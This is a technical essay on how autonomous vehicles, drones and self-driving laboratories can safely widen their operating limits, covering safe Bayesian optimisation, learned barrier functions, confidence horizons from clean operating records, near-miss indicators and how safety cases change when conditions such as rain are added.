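SafeOpt checks every point on a grid. Sui and colleagues used 50 values for each of two variables in their simulations, or 2,500 points. Six variables with 50 values each would need more than 15 billion. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) searches along one line at a time. The calculation is simple because the safe set on a line is an interval that can expand only at its two ends, but each search covers only a small part of the possible settings. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* avoids the grid by using the Gaussian process itself to choose the most informative safe test.

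SafeOpt also uses tests to enlarge the safe set in useless directions. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises it for expanding even towards settings already known to be poor, and proposes a method that expands only where the best setting might be. This matters for a widening step because the developer usually wants something specific, such as a higher speed, and each test near the edge of the safe set adds risk.

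SafeOpt can also miss a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one. Suppose a drone vibrates dangerously between 20 and 22 m/s but flies smoothly above that. SafeOpt would stop just below 20 m/s because it can enlarge the safe set only in small certified steps. It might never discover the faster safe region, and engineers would need separate evidence to start there.

Sudden changes are even harder to handle. As Kehoe warned about flutter, an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. A Lipschitz constant large enough to allow for that would make each step tiny, but a smaller one would make the certificates false.

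The rule also needs a distance between the tested point and the new one. Speeds, loads and rainfall have natural scales, but there is no obvious number for how much two cities differ, or how much a street of commuters differs from one of children leaving school. Developers can invent a measure, but they would then have to show that safety changes gradually with it. These methods are therefore best suited to adding physical states to an envelope, and provide much weaker evidence that a system is safe in new surroundings.

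### Learning how a machine moves

SafeOpt treats every test as a separate choice, but a moving machine can't jump from one state to another. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) therefore limits exploration to states that the machine can safely reach and return from. It concentrates measurements near the boundary of that region and, given a known Lipschitz constant, guarantees that exploration finishes in finite time.

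Other methods learn how the machine moves and work out the safe set from that. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) did this for the region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller will bring the machine back to a desired state. Engineers choose a function V that is zero at the desired state and grows with distance from it, like the height of a marble in a bowl. If V falls at every step from every state where V ≤ c, a machine that starts in one of those states can't leave them.

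When the motion is uncertain, V must fall even in the worst case within the confidence bounds. Suppose a Gaussian process predicts that V will fall by 0.5 in the next step, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With β = 2, V might rise by 0.1, so the state doesn't qualify. If nearby measurements reduce the standard deviation to 0.2, V falls by at least 0.1, and the engineers can raise c to include that state. Berkenkamp and colleagues later extended the approach to safe model-based reinforcement learning, which improves the controller as well as the model. Both improvements can enlarge the region.

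Fisac and colleagues combined learning with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the best safety margin any control can maintain. They add a disturbance to the model and compute the margin for the worst disturbance within some bound. For example, if a car's brakes nominally deliver 6 m/s² and a disturbance could take away up to 3 m/s², the car is guaranteed 3 m/s² of braking. If measurements support a disturbance bound of 1 m/s², the guarantee rises to 5 m/s² and the safe set grows. The system keeps comparing new measurements with the learned bound and becomes more cautious when they disagree.

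Learning model predictive control, developed by Rosolia and Borrelli, suits machines that repeat the same task, such as a car driving laps. In each cycle, the controller plans a short distance ahead and requires the plan to end in a state that the car visited during an earlier successful lap. From there, the car could follow the rest of the old lap to the finish. The stored states do the same job as the small proven set B in the implicit method of runtime assurance. After each completed run, the controller adds the new states to its collection:

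safe set after run j = safe set after run j − 1, plus every state visited in run j.

Using the completed run avoids a search for a barrier function, because the run demonstrates a way to finish. The basic argument holds only if the same commands from the same state always have the same effect. For example, a lap driven on a dry, empty track doesn't show that the car could complete it in the wet or in traffic.

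### Learning a barrier function

A safety filter based on a barrier function h relies on a prediction of how each command changes h. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, learn the error in this prediction. After each run of the machine, they fit a correction to all the data collected so far and build a new filter for the next run. Because the new filter may take the machine into unfamiliar states, they blend it with the original controller and increase the new filter's share as their trust in the correction grows.

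The method was tested on a Segway with a filter that limits how far and how fast it may tip. In simulation, the Segway's mass and electrical properties differed by up to 15% from the values in the filter's model. The method reached safe behaviour in simulation and on a real machine, but only after several runs. In early runs the filter's model is still inaccurate and the machine can exceed the limits, so it needs some other protection while it learns.

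*Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method intended to keep a system safe from the first moment. In its example, a cruise control system must keep its distance from the car in front. The system continually checks whether its estimate of braking's effect is accurate enough. If the uncertainty reaches a critical level, it brakes and measures the response, even when the car in front is far away. By the time braking becomes urgent, the system should be able to predict how its own car will respond.

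The published test was a simulation, and the model treats the effect of a command as proportional to its size, so gentle braking would be enough to predict how the car responds to hard braking. On a real wet road, the tyres may grip well at 1 m/s² but slide at 3 m/s², so predictions from a gentle test could dangerously overestimate how well the car brakes.

Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, separate learning from operation. They fit a model to existing data, then search for a barrier function that works for every motion within the model's confidence bounds. A solver looks for a state where the candidate function fails, and the search continues until the solver finds none. The result holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables and ε is the error probability permitted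 for each. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 98% for two variables and 94% for six.

The demonstration uses a jet engine model. The method assumes that engineers know exactly how commands affect the machine and need to learn only the rest of its motion. This assumption fails for the car on a wet road, because engineers don't know the effect of the brakes.

### A safe set built in flight

Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee (2022), in *Gaussian Control Barrier Functions*, built a safe set during the flight of a small quadrotor. They used a Gaussian process as the barrier function itself. In flight, the function was

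h(x) = μ(x) − 4σ²(x),

so places with few measurements had a low value and lay outside the safe set. A person steered with a joystick, and a safety filter corrected commands that would have taken the quadrotor out of the set.

At the start, the safe set contained only the quadrotor's initial position. Each measurement combined the distances to two obstacles. The set was larger after 15 samples and larger still after 31. After more than 300, it covered much of the flight area and excluded both obstacles. Khan and colleagues show this growth in maps but give no areas, so each sample's contribution is hard to judge.

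The filter ran 50 times a second on a ground computer. Building the function from 500 samples took 25 milliseconds, and adding one more sample took 4 milliseconds. Without shortcuts, the time for an exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of samples, so doubling the data would make it take about eight times as long.

In another test, the quadrotor had to stay within a circle while the researchers added noise to its position readings. With an ordinary barrier function, it crossed the boundary and went further out as the noise increased. It stayed inside with the Gaussian version, because that function shrank the safe set to allow for the noise.

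This is good evidence that a real machine can enlarge its safe set in flight, but the test was easier because no sensor had to detect the obstacles. The computer calculated the distances from their known positions and then added noise. The proof also places no limit on the strength of the commands, whereas a real vehicle has limited thrust or braking. Finally, subtracting 4σ² doesn't give a fixed level of confidence. When σ is 0.1, 4σ² equals only 0.4 standard deviations, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that the true value is lower than h.

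*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to robots that must obey several rules, such as limits on both speed and tilt. A new setting must satisfy the lower bound for every rule. This suits vehicles, because evidence that a car can stop in a shorter distance would not justify a higher speed that made it unstable in corners.

### Better brakes, then rain

Suppose engineers measure many emergency stops on dry roads. The braking rate averages 6 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² between stops. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 5 m/s², and they adopt this as the new guarantee in place of 3 m/s². The stopping condition becomes

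0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 40,

and the permitted speed rises from about 14.1 to 17.7 m/s, or from 51 to 64 km/h. At 14 m/s, the distance needed for braking alone falls from 32.7 to 19.6 m, so the safe set now includes many states that the filter previously had to avoid.

The engineers have to use the variation between stops, not the uncertainty of the average. After 10,000 stops they would know the average precisely, but the next stop could still be weaker than average. If the rates follow a normal distribution, about 2% of stops fall below 5 m/s². That is far too many for a safety guarantee, so a real developer would subtract more or find out what causes the weak stops.

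If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs about 87 m to stop from 17.7 m/s. It would hit an obstacle first seen 40 m away at 49 km/h. Under the old limit it would have hit the same obstacle at 29 km/h, with roughly a third of the energy. The dry-road data were accurate, and the larger safe set was correct for dry roads. But the old assumption had also given some protection in conditions it was never meant to cover, and the update removed much of that protection.

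When replacing a cautious assumption with a measured value, a developer should check what other risks the assumption covered. The new speed limit relies on a domain monitor to recognise wet roads, whereas the old limit left somewhat more margin if the monitor failed.

### Making the safe set smaller again

Brakes wear, loads change and roads freeze, so a safe set sometimes has to shrink. SafeOpt never removes a point it has certified, and it keeps only the overlap between each new confidence interval and all the earlier ones. If dry-road tests put the braking rate between 5 and 7 m/s² and later tests put it between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², the intervals don't overlap. This should alert engineers that the system has changed, but the algorithm includes no response to it.

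One remedy is to discard old data, which lets the estimate follow gradual wear but also loses useful knowledge of rare conditions. Another is to make road wetness a variable in the model, so that dry and wet measurements support separate limits. This works only for changes that designers thought to measure. Guerrier and colleagues note that a robot in a changing environment has to keep learning and therefore keep exploring, so the risk of testing never entirely ends.

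Shrinking the safe set is also more urgent than enlarging it. A car can wait months for permission to drive faster, but when the road becomes wet, it may already be outside its new safe set. At a braking rate of 2 m/s², the permitted speed is 11.7 m/s. Slowing to that speed from 17.7 m/s takes about 3 seconds, during which the car covers 44 m, more than the 40 m it can see ahead. For most of that time, the car is not guaranteed to be able to stop for an obstacle. The system must detect the change before the car reaches the wet section, or keep enough margin in dry weather to remain safe if the warning comes late.

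### Learning in service or between releases

Khan's quadrotor changed its own safe set many times a second. Updating during operation lets a machine adapt to conditions nobody could predict, such as a new load. But engineers can't review each change before it takes effect, so the safety argument has to cover every safe set the algorithm might produce. A faulty sensor or an incorrect Lipschitz constant can enlarge the set without anyone noticing.

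In offline learning, the fleet records data while its safety limits stay fixed. Engineers fit a new model, look for states where it fails and repeat earlier tests before releasing the update. This is slower, but the approved version stays the same between releases, and engineers can restore it if the new one causes problems. Regulators can also judge a fixed version much more easily than a car that changes its own limits.

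A sensible compromise is to let a car tighten its limits immediately but relax them beyond the approved values only after a review. A car that measures poor grip could then slow down at once and return to its approved speed when the road dries. A false reading would delay the car but would not make it exceed its approved speed. Slowing down on a fast road is also risky, so engineers would still need to check how the car does it.

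Fleet size also affects this choice. If each of 1,000 cars learns its own limits by a method with a 1% chance of wrongly certifying unsafe limits as safe, about ten cars could have unsafe limits at any time. If the developer uses the same method to learn one set of limits for the whole fleet, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 cars are unsafe; otherwise, all are safe. The expected number of unsafe cars is the same, but with shared limits, a single review before release could catch the error for the whole fleet.

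## How much past safe operation says about the next step

The learning methods in the previous section enlarge a safe set by measuring something, such as how hard a car can brake. For many widening steps, no single measurement can show that the step is safe, so the developer relies on the system's record instead. For example, a developer whose cars have driven a long way without a serious accident may ask to run more of them, or to run them somewhere new. Statisticians can calculate how much a clean record supports running more cars in the same place, but the record is much weaker evidence for running them somewhere new.

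### 275 million miles

In 2013, there were about 1.09 road fatalities in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. Call this rate p. If every mile carries the same independent chance p of a fatality, a car completes n miles without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they match the average driver. Setting the probability to 5% gives the answer:

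(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p ≈ 275 million miles.

In the slides *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini translates this into 100 vehicles driving non-stop at 25 mph for 12.5 years.

Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 fatalities in 275 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer would need a car many times safer than the level it was trying to prove.

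The "95% confidence" means that a car no better than the average driver would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It doesn't mean that this car has a 95% probability of meeting the target, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the first mile.

### What prior confidence contributes

Bayesian inference combines earlier beliefs with new data. It normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible fatality rate. Engineers rarely have grounds for so much detail, and many choose a mathematically convenient curve. When the data contain no fatalities, the shape of that curve can largely determine the answer.

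Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The engineers state only what they can defend, such as a probability θ that the rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The method then considers every prior distribution that agrees with this statement and reports the lowest resulting confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved which prior is the worst. When there have been no fatalities, it puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. After n clean miles, the confidence that the car meets the target is at least

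θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the engineers are 90% confident, before any road testing, that their car is 100 times safer than the average driver. Then 69 million clean miles are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average driver. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million clean miles, well above the classical figure.

This reduces the driving needed, but engineers must have most of the confidence before they start. The 69 million miles raise it from 90% to 95%, and engineers who began at 95% would not need to drive at all. The difficulty now is justifying 90% confidence that a car is extraordinarily safe before it has been on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of that confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, as in runtime assurance. However, the subsystem's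 benefit depends on which dangerous situations the primary controller creates, so its record with one controller doesn't carry over to another. Strigini says that the very strong prior claims needed are not commonly believable yet.

If there is a single fatality, the same method requires engineers with 90% prior confidence to have about 1.6 billion miles of driving instead of 69 million. The worst prior now contains only a nearly perfect car, with one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, and a car just worse than the target. A fatality is far more likely with the second. This prior is very pessimistic, since a real car could easily lie between the two, but the engineers' 90% confidence alone does not rule it out.

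### The confidence horizon

A regulator deciding on next year's permit may not need to know the fatality rate to such precision. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask instead how likely the system is to complete a limited amount of future operation without a mishap (the harmful event being assessed). The confidence horizon is the largest amount of future operation for which the probability of avoiding a mishap stays above a required level.

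Let P be the prior probability that the system's design contains no dangerous fault, so that its mishap rate is zero. Otherwise, the system has a fault and its mishap rate is some unknown positive number. Suppose the system has completed an amount T of operation without a mishap, and the regulator is considering a further kT. Let y be the probability that a faulty system would complete the first T without a mishap. If conditions stay the same, the probability that it also completes the next kT without a mishap is yᵏ.

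The clean record could have come about in two ways. Either the system has no fault, with probability P, or it has one and got through anyway, with probability (1 − P)y. Bayes' theorem divides the second by the total to give the probability that a fault is still there. Multiplying by the chance that the fault causes a mishap in the next kT gives

probability of a mishap = (1 − P)y(1 − yᵏ) / [P + (1 − P)y].

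Nobody knows y, so the conservative answer is the maximum of this expression over all y between 0 and 1. A prior that spreads the faulty cases over several rates can't give a larger value, because its result is a weighted average of the results for single rates.

With P = 0.92 and k = 5, the maximum is 4.8%, at y ≈ 0.69. The developer can therefore claim about 95% confidence that no mishap will occur during five times as much operation as the system has already completed. The worst-case fault had a 69% chance of causing no mishap so far and has an 84% chance of causing one in the next stage. A more frequent fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a much rarer one would probably not cause one in the next stage.

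The formula depends on the length of operation only through the ratio k, so one clean month gives the same confidence in the next five months as one clean year gives in the next five years. But a clean record alone can't justify confidence. If P is zero, the worst-case mishap probability approaches 100% for any k, because nothing rules out a fault so frequent that the system got through its past operation only by luck. If P is 0.92, the system has at least a 92% chance of never having a mishap, even before its first trip. A period of clean operation raises that lower bound to about 95% for the next five periods of the same length, or 98% for the next one.

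Bishop and colleagues calculated how large P must be for different claims, and the table shows their results. The second column applies to a growing fleet, which the next part explains.

| Future operation ÷ past operation (k) | Future time ÷ past time, steadily growing fleet | P for 90% confidence | P for 95% confidence | P for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
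| 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 9.05 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Small steps need much less prior confidence than large ones. A developer who starts with even odds that a system is free of dangerous faults can, after a period of safe operation, claim 95% confidence that the system will operate safely for a further period one-fifth as long. For a step 100 times as long as the past operation, the claim depends almost entirely on the prior odds.

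### Horizons for a growing fleet

The confidence horizon is an amount of operation, such as vehicle-months, but permits run for calendar time. For a fleet of constant size, the two are proportional. With k = 5, two clean months would give a developer the required confidence for the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot, and five clean years would be enough for the remaining 25 years of a 30-year working life.

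A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster. Suppose vehicles enter service at a constant rate r and all drive equally often. After time t, the fleet has completed rt²/2 of operation. The total permitted by the end of the horizon is k + 1 times as much, and the fleet reaches it after a further time h, where

r(t + h)²/2 = (k + 1)rt²/2, so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

For k = 5, the factor is √6 − 1, or about 1.45, so one clean year now supports about another year and five months instead of five years. The rate r cancels out, so as long as it stays constant, a factory making ten cars a month gets the same horizon in calendar time as one making a thousand. Once the developer retires old vehicles as fast as it adds new ones, the fleet stops growing and the factor rises back towards 5.

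Raising production immediately shortens the horizon. After five years of steady growth, the horizon is about 7.2 years. If the developer then doubles production, it drops to 5.8 years, and if the developer quadruples production, it drops to 4.5 years. After quadrupling, it takes about three more years of safe operation for the horizon to return to 7.2 years.

The horizon shrinks most in calendar time at the end of a pilot, when the fleet starts to grow. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run on a restricted site for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. The horizon is then 600 vehicle-months, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If the factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, it lasts only about ten months. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months. The developer can therefore choose a growth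 rate that leaves enough time to find and fix problems.

A fleet can grow exponentially while confidence stays constant. In Strigini's example, one vehicle-year without a mishap supports five more. If those are also free of mishaps, the total of six supports another 30. Each stage carries a risk of up to about 5%, but the probability of a mishap over the whole life of the fleet is at most 1 − P, or 8% here, whatever the fault is. That may be acceptable if a mishap would damage cargo, but not if it would kill many people. Rapid growth also means that, if a fault does exist, more vehicles will have it when it first appears.

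### What the calculation assumes

A mishap rate of exactly zero is plausible only for simple systems. A driverless truck in a mine might have a basic obstacle detector and an emergency brake that engineers can verify almost completely. A car in city traffic relies on learned perception, so it is unlikely to be faultless.

For such a car, engineers can assume a very low accident rate instead of zero, as long as that rate adds little risk over the period considered. Bishop and colleagues use a rate of 10⁻⁸ accidents per kilometre and assume the engineers are 80% confident that the car's rate is no higher. The calculation behind the table then gives k = 3 at 90% confidence, so the fleet can next complete three times as much driving as it already has. If one test car runs for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the third, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months and can complete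 another 39, which would take the nine cars just over four months. At 10,000 km per car per month, even 100 vehicle-months at the assumed rate would add only a 1% chance of an accident.

This approximation fails as the fleet grows. At a rate of 10⁻⁸ accidents per kilometre, the expected number of accidents over 100 million kilometres is one, so the assumed rate is no longer close enough to zero. The method also can't show that the car's accident rate is lower than the engineers stated, however long it drives without an accident. Justifying a lower starting rate requires other evidence, such as more verification or simulated driving.

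The calculation also requires that no mishap has happened yet. One mishap caused by the design proves that the rate isn't zero, so P falls to zero. Bishop and colleagues defend this response for early operation. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and one happens within the first 100,000, the developer should stop and reconsider. But even a car that exactly meets this target has a 10% chance of an accident within ten million kilometres and about a 50% chance within 70 million. Their method can't distinguish bad luck from an unsafe car at that stage. Much later, when there have been enough accidents to estimate a rate directly, ordinary statistics suffice.

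The system must also stay the same for the calculation to hold. Developers of driverless cars update their software often, so the calculation strictly applies only between one update and the next, unless they can show that each new version is at least as safe as the last.

Finally, the calculation treats trips as independent. Real trips come in runs with similar weather, routes and traffic, so a long failure-free record may partly reflect easy conditions. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how worst-case confidence in the software changes when an assessor has some doubt about independence. Failure-free operation raised confidence at first, but beyond a certain point more of it lowered confidence, eventually towards zero, because an implausibly long run of successes began to look more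 like the result of easy conditions than of a safe system. The decline came later when the assessor had less doubt about independence and more prior confidence in the software.

Salako and Muhammad also warn about incomplete records. In one of their examples, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total of four failures, the assessor has to assume what types they were. They show that an assumption meant to be cautious can still produce too much confidence, because the mathematics is conservative only about the evidence it includes.

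### Why summer driving does not vouch for winter

The formula above used y for past operation and yᵏ for future operation, which is correct only if the mix of conditions stays the same. If it changes, the second probability needs its own symbol, z:

probability of a mishap = (1 − P)y(1 − z) / [P + (1 − P)y].

Suppose a fault causes mishaps only on ice, and all past operation took place in summer. A car with the fault was certain to get through the summer without a mishap, so y = 1. If winter is almost certain to expose the fault, z is close to 0, and the mishap probability is close to 1 − P, or 8%. It was the same before the first summer trip and would be the same after a thousand summers without a mishap. The prior may also not apply in winter, because engineers who arrived at 92% by testing on dry roads have little basis for using that figure on ice.

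The record still has some value if the new conditions were present before but less common. Suppose it rained during 5% of past driving and will rain during 50% of future driving, while the risks on wet and dry roads each stay the same. At worst, faults appear only in rain, and the overall mishap rate rises tenfold. The horizon then shrinks to a tenth, so two clean months support one further month instead of ten. For snow, which the car has never driven in, the possible increase has no limit and the horizon is zero.

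This calculation also holds only if future rain resembles past rain. If the record contains only drizzle, the tenfold allowance doesn't cover a storm.

A clean record is therefore much better evidence that a system can safely operate more under the same conditions than that it can operate safely under new ones. Adding cars with the same software to the same streets at the same hours can leave the mix of conditions unchanged, as the confidence horizon assumes. But a larger fleet may also attract different passengers or serve streets that a few test cars seldom reached. A developer should compare the old and new mixes before treating a larger fleet as only an increase in exposure.

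### Versions and places thought to be better

An upgraded car's earlier safety record should count for something, especially if the upgrade was meant to make the car safer. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much it should count. Their calculation includes a second belief, the probability φ that the fatality rate of the new version, B, is no higher than that of the old version, A. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves from city A to city B.

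Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for the 95% claim above. If the engineers are certain that B is no worse, the claim applies to B without further testing. If they are 99% sure, B must still drive about 19 million miles without a fatality. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than A needed with no earlier version to rely on. Zhao and colleagues explain that the engineers started with a 90% belief that A itself was 100 times safer than the average driver, whereas for B they have only the weaker belief that it is no worse than A.

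More experience with A can even increase the distance that B must drive. Up to a point, A's clean miles reduce that distance because they suggest that A is safe and that B therefore is too. But after a very long clean record, the worst-case explanation is that A is nearly perfect while B is not. The required distance then starts to rise again, because it depends mainly on the engineers' small doubt about the upgrade.

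Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to an unchanged car that has driven in autumn and winter and now moves on to spring and summer. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. For the modest claim that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios, they report a worst-case confidence after 200 clean summer scenarios of 84.4% without winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 more clean summer scenarios would, and further winter scenarios add less and less.

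The paper's exact numbers need checking. It omits the proof, and its stated assumptions allow a prior that puts 80% on a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. Without winter evidence, that prior gives 82.7% after 200 clean summer scenarios, which is below the 84.4% that the paper gives as the worst case. The earlier results support the paper's general conclusion that old evidence counts for something, but much less than it would if it came from the new conditions.

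These methods suit a move to easier conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deliberately chose a move from winter to summer, and even then the "no worse" belief could be wrong, for instance if the car handles rain well but a low sun badly. Most widening steps move to harder conditions. A developer that wants to add snow or motorway speeds can't honestly claim that the new conditions are probably no more dangerous, so φ is low. In Zhao and colleagues' calculation, if φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence in B is zero, however good the record in A is.

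One way to address this is to test in harder conditions than the planned service. Strigini mentions vehicles that go through demanding tests before they enter a gentler environment. This makes it much easier to defend the belief that service will be no worse than the tests, although someone must still be in the car, or watching it, during the tests.

### Hundreds of clean runs in a laboratory

The same statistics apply to self-driving laboratories, which use AI to plan experiments and robots to carry them out. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety framework that would let a system move from human-supervised operation to autonomous operation within set bounds after a sufficient incident-free history, "typically hundreds of successful operations". An incident would automatically return the system to human-supervised operation until its operators had found and corrected the cause.

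Suppose the system completes 300 operations without an incident. The classical calculation gives

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01.

The laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 operations cause an incident. At 50 operations a day, that limit still allows about one incident every two days. This rate might be acceptable for spilled water but not for a runaway chemical reaction. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the system would need about 30,000 clean operations.

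The confidence horizon is a reason for similar caution. If the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault is 0.5, 300 clean operations support 95% confidence in only 60 more. If it is 0.92, they support the same confidence in 1,500 more, but that confidence comes mostly from the laboratory's design and verification rather than the 300 runs.

Three hundred safe transfers of water between test tubes provide little evidence about whether the system can safely heat a reactive mixture. The system also had a supervisor throughout those runs, and promotion would reduce that supervision. The supervisor may have stopped several dangerous operations before they became incidents, in which case the 300 clean runs show that the system and its supervisor are safe together. To estimate how the system would do with less supervision, the laboratory should count every operation the supervisor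 had to stop as a failure.

The rule sensibly ties more autonomy to performance instead of a timetable, and automatic demotion limits the harm from a mistaken promotion. It would be stronger if it set a maximum incident rate for each kind of operation and derived the required number of runs from that rate.

### Near misses and other leading indicators

Because mishaps are rare, developers look for events that happen more often. Safety researchers call accidents and injuries lagging indicators, since they measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses or the number of times a human driver has to take over, are supposed to predict future harm.

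A developer can use near misses to estimate a fleet's fatality rate without waiting for anyone to die, but the estimate depends on the ratio of deaths to near misses. If there is one death for every 1,000 near misses, a fleet with 100 near misses in 20 million miles would have about one death every 200 million miles, roughly half the average driver's rate. If the true ratio is one in 200, the fleet would have one death every 40 million miles, more than twice the average driver's rate. Estimating the ratio directly requires data on deaths, which near misses were meant to replace.

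The proportion of near misses that end in a death can also change when a system is allowed to operate in new conditions. A car that brakes late for a cyclist at 30 km/h may stop just in time, but the same delay at 60 km/h may kill the cyclist. If faster roads produce half as many near misses per mile but each is three times as likely to end in a death, the near-miss rate falls by half while the death rate rises by 50%.

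Takeovers by human drivers, known as disengagements, are also a flawed measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues point out that a nervous driver may take over when there is no danger, while an inattentive one may miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the car improves, drivers tend to trust it more and watch it less, so takeovers can become rarer partly because drivers no longer notice when they are needed. A developer under pressure to report fewer takeovers may also discourage drivers from making them.

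If a monitor brakes automatically and no collision follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can use data from before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it. The result depends on the simulation, particularly its assumptions about how other road users would react.

Even an accurate downward trend in disengagements can mislead. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) fitted statistical models to 51 months of disengagement data from the driverless-car company Waymo. It found that the forecasts could help to plan future tests, but it advises against using them to decide whether a car is safe. A trend describes the average effect of many updates, whereas the safety decision concerns the latest one, which could have made the car worse. The forecast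 would not reflect this until failures had started to appear.

Leading indicators are a more reliable reason to stop than to expand. A sudden rise in near misses after an update, or in the first weeks of a wider service, justifies a pause even if nobody knows exactly how many would have ended in a crash. A fall in near misses can support expansion only if the developer can show that they are still as easy to detect and no more likely to end in harm. Each near miss also gives engineers a specific fault to look for. Fixing that fault may make the system safer, but the repaired version must build its own safety record.

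## What a widening step does to a certified safety case

A record of past operation is only one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside others such as brake tests, a proof about the backup controller and a list of hazards. When a developer adds rain to a domain approved for dry weather, some of this evidence stops supporting the top claim and some is unaffected. The rest seems unaffected until an engineer checks the assumptions behind it and finds that they depend on dry weather.

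### A small safety case for dry daylight

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument of a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. The diagram also records the context in which the claims apply.

In this example, a service of twenty driverless taxis is approved to operate on mapped city streets in dry daylight at up to 50 km/h. The top claim of its safety case is that the taxis pose no unreasonable risk under those conditions. The context is the ODD, the software version and the size of the fleet. The table lists seven subclaims and uses the braking figures from the earlier example.

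| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | After the developer adds rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi detects obstacles 40 m ahead | Recordings from dry days | The view is clear | Fails |
| It can stop within 40 m | Brake tests and a proof | Braking of at least 3 m/s² | Fails |
| The switch passes on a brake command in time | Timing tests on the computer | The hardware stays the same | Survives |
| The domain monitor detects an exit in time | Track tests with sprinklers | Any rain counts as an exit | Appears to survive |
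| The taxi can pull over safely | Trials on the approved streets | Drivers behind can stop | Appears to survive |
| Engineers have dealt with every hazard | Hazard analysis | The list is complete | Appears to survive |
| The taxis have a good record | 2 million km without a serious crash | Future driving resembles past driving | Appears to survive |

The claims about detection and braking no longer hold. If a wet road reduces the guaranteed braking rate to 2 m/s², a taxi at 50 km/h needs about 55 m to stop instead of 39 m. The proof is still correct, and engineers can reuse it with the new braking rate. The timing tests remain valid because rain doesn't slow the computer.

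The last four claims are harder to judge because the evidence for them is still accurate. Under the old approval, the domain monitor only had to distinguish wet from dry. Under the new one, it would have to distinguish moderate rain, which is permitted, from a downpour, which is not, and the sprinkler tests provide no evidence that it can.

Similarly, a taxi may pull over in the rain exactly as it did in the trials, but the driver behind may be unable to stop. The engineers dealt with every hazard on their list, but the list leaves out aquaplaning, spray from lorries and pedestrians running with their hoods up, because the taxi was restricted to dry roads. The taxi did drive the 2 million km, but only on dry roads.

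Even with this much evidence from dry conditions, it is safer to write the claims about rain first and then identify the few that the evidence supports. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, warn that engineers who gather evidence before writing the argument tend to fit the argument to the evidence they have. They link this bias to severe incidents in aviation, citing the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod.

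### New weather, new software or both

If the developer extends the taxi's operation to rain without changing the software, all the existing evidence still applies in dry weather. The developer also needs evidence about wet streets and about the change from dry to wet, when the taxi has to slow down before the road becomes slippery.

If the developer retrains the network but still limits operation to dry daylight, the brake tests and the hazard list remain largely valid. The developer can reuse the recordings but not the old test results, which came from a different network. The operating record also comes from the old version, so it counts only partly for the new one.

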